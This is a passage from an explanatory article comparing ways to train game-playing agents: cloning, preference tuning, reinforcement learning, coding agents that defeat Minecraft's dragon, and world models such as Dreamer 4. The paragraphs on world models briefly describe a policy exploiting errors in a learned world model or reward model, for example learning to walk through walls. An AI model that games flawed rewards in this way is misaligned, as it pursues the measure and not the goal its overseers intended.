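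Lumine 2 is strong evidence that training on many games can produce an agent that plays for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that imitation alone is enough, because the amount of recorded play does not show whether reinforcement learning also contributed. The agent's reliability is also unclear. Faisal notes that the published results don't include success rates for individual games or the number of retries, so the agent could have lost many fights on the way to finishing a story.

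The variety of the training data may matter as much as the amount. Kaneko (2026) reports in *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない* on a study in which 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not make an AI better at other games. The first Lumine trained on a similar amount of Genshin Impact, yet without further training it completed the five-hour opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail and a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves. This may be partly because those games resemble Genshin Impact more than most games resemble Minecraft.

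Changing the loss can also improve imitation, as Game-TARS did to discourage repeated actions, but it does not teach the agent which of two good-looking results people prefer.

### When control is no longer the main problem

According to Zou, low-level control is no longer Lumine 2's main bottleneck. Its recurring failures instead suggest weaknesses in memory and in learning from what happens during the current game. Much of the effort in Minecraft went into getting agents to move and press keys competently. If broad training can provide these skills, the hybrid's preference stage can be used mainly to choose between results.

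The first Lumine kept up to 20 recent steps in short-term memory, about four seconds of play, and used its written reasoning as a longer record. Lumine 2 keeps the last 24 seconds in detail and a less detailed record of several minutes. An agent building in a Minecraft village needs this kind of memory to distinguish its own blocks from the village's, and so does any reward model that scores it.

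Finishing a story also differs from building a tasteful house because the game's rules determine whether a mission is complete, and a player who reaches the end has succeeded however awkwardly they played. An agent that copied many players could learn to build houses in a village's style, but it would copy the dull houses as well.

People can reduce this problem by choosing which recordings to copy. This uses human judgement without training a reward model, and it worked in Bleeding Edge. But it discards what people know about bad attempts, and that information proved useful in preference goal tuning. Selecting recordings also cannot produce a house better than the best one available.

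### Goals that a program can check

If a program can tell whether the agent succeeded, reinforcement learning can use the true goal as its reward, which avoids most of the problems with human labels. For example, a count of diamonds stays correct even when the agent behaves in new ways, whereas a learned reward may not.

Reinforcement learning with a correct reward takes a great deal of play. VPT trained for more than a million episodes to make a diamond pickaxe, and the correct reward did not prevent forgetting or make rare behaviour easy to discover.

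Checkable goals can also be a poor substitute for what people want. Abramson and colleagues trained one version of their playroom agent on six automatic tests, such as counting objects or putting one object beside another. It did well on those tests but poorly on people's requests, which were much more varied. The version trained on human judgements, without any reward from the tests, did much better with people.

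Companionship is even harder to test automatically. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent, built on the company's Gemini models, that has progressed from following instructions to being an interactive gaming companion. A program can check whether such an agent collected the wood a player asked for, but it can't easily check whether the player enjoyed the agent's company or wanted it to take over the task.

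General-purpose AI models can now reach difficult, checkable goals in Minecraft without training on recordings of the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four coding agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Each agent controlled a player by writing programs with Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. The agents divided the work and used the game's chat and a shared memory to tell each other what they learned.

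They defeated the dragon on Easy difficulty after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They had iron tools within 14 minutes and reached the dragon's dimension after about 13.5 hours. Destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon took another 13 hours. The team wrote 2,783 programs, or one every 35 seconds, and died 605 times.

Having the agent write programs avoids many of the hybrid's problems. A program can repeat a long sequence of actions exactly, so the agent does not have to predict each key press. When a program fails, the agent can read what went wrong and rewrite the program. GoUp won the 2022 BASALT competition partly because people scripted the difficult actions by hand, and these agents can write such scripts themselves.

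This method takes time for failed attempts and needs a game that programs can control. BASALT's rules would not allow this setup, because agents must act on the screen image and a little inventory information. A player who died in the dragon task could return and try again, but in BASALT death ends the attempt, and an agent that tests a faulty building program in a village may damage the houses.

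A coding agent could probably build a house with straight walls and a working door more reliably than a cloned policy could. People would still need to judge whether the house suits its village. They could compare several finished designs, and the agent could use their answers to revise its program. Each comparison would then be about a complete design that the agent can reproduce, instead of thousands of key presses. This way of combining coding agents with human preferences is plausible, but the dragon experiment did not test this kind of task.

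### Practising in a learned copy of the game

Reinforcement learning normally requires a huge amount of play, which takes a long time if the game runs slowly. A world model reduces the amount of real play needed. It is a network that learns from recordings to predict what the game will show after each action, and a policy can practise on those predictions instead.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent trained with this method. It first learned from recorded Minecraft play and then improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model. It was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself. Finding diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

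This method lets the policy practise recovering from its own mistakes, which addresses one of cloning's main weaknesses. But the world model has to predict correctly what happens after those mistakes, including ones that are rare in the recordings. If it wrongly predicts that the agent can walk through a wall, reinforcement learning may teach the agent to try. This resembles overoptimisation of a reward model, except that the error is in the world model.

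A world model also does not indicate whether a house is attractive. Collecting diamonds suits this kind of training because the recordings show when players obtain items, and a program can turn those events into rewards. To learn to build attractive houses, the policy would need both the world model and a reward model trained on human comparisons, and it could exploit errors in either. The world model would still be useful for producing many attempts without running the game, if it could keep a building consistent while the agent walked around it for several minutes.

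### Matching the method to the task

Human preferences are most useful when the agent sometimes produces good results already and people can recognise them quickly. If a program can recognise success, asking people usually adds cost and errors. For a long task that only people can judge, the most promising approach is to get building skills from broad imitation or written programs and use preferences mainly to choose between finished results. None of the experiments above tests that approach on a full BASALT house, so the last row of the table is a suggestion.

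| Kind of task | Method with the best case | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short request that people judge, such as moving an object in the playroom | Cloning followed by a preference stage | Many labels, and a clone that already succeeds sometimes |
| Long story with guided missions | Training on recorded play from many games | Thousands of hours of recordings, and limited memory |
| Checkable goal in a game that runs quickly, such as a diamond pickaxe | Cloning followed by reinforcement learning on the true goal | Very many attempts, and protection against forgetting |
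| Checkable goal with recordings but little access to the game | Reinforcement learning in a world model | Errors in the predicted game |
| Checkable goal in a game that programs can control, such as defeating the dragon | General-purpose coding agents | Many failed attempts, and access to a programming interface |
| Long task that people judge, such as a tasteful village house | Broad imitation or programs for building, with preferences between finished results | Slow comparisons, and no direct test of the full combination |
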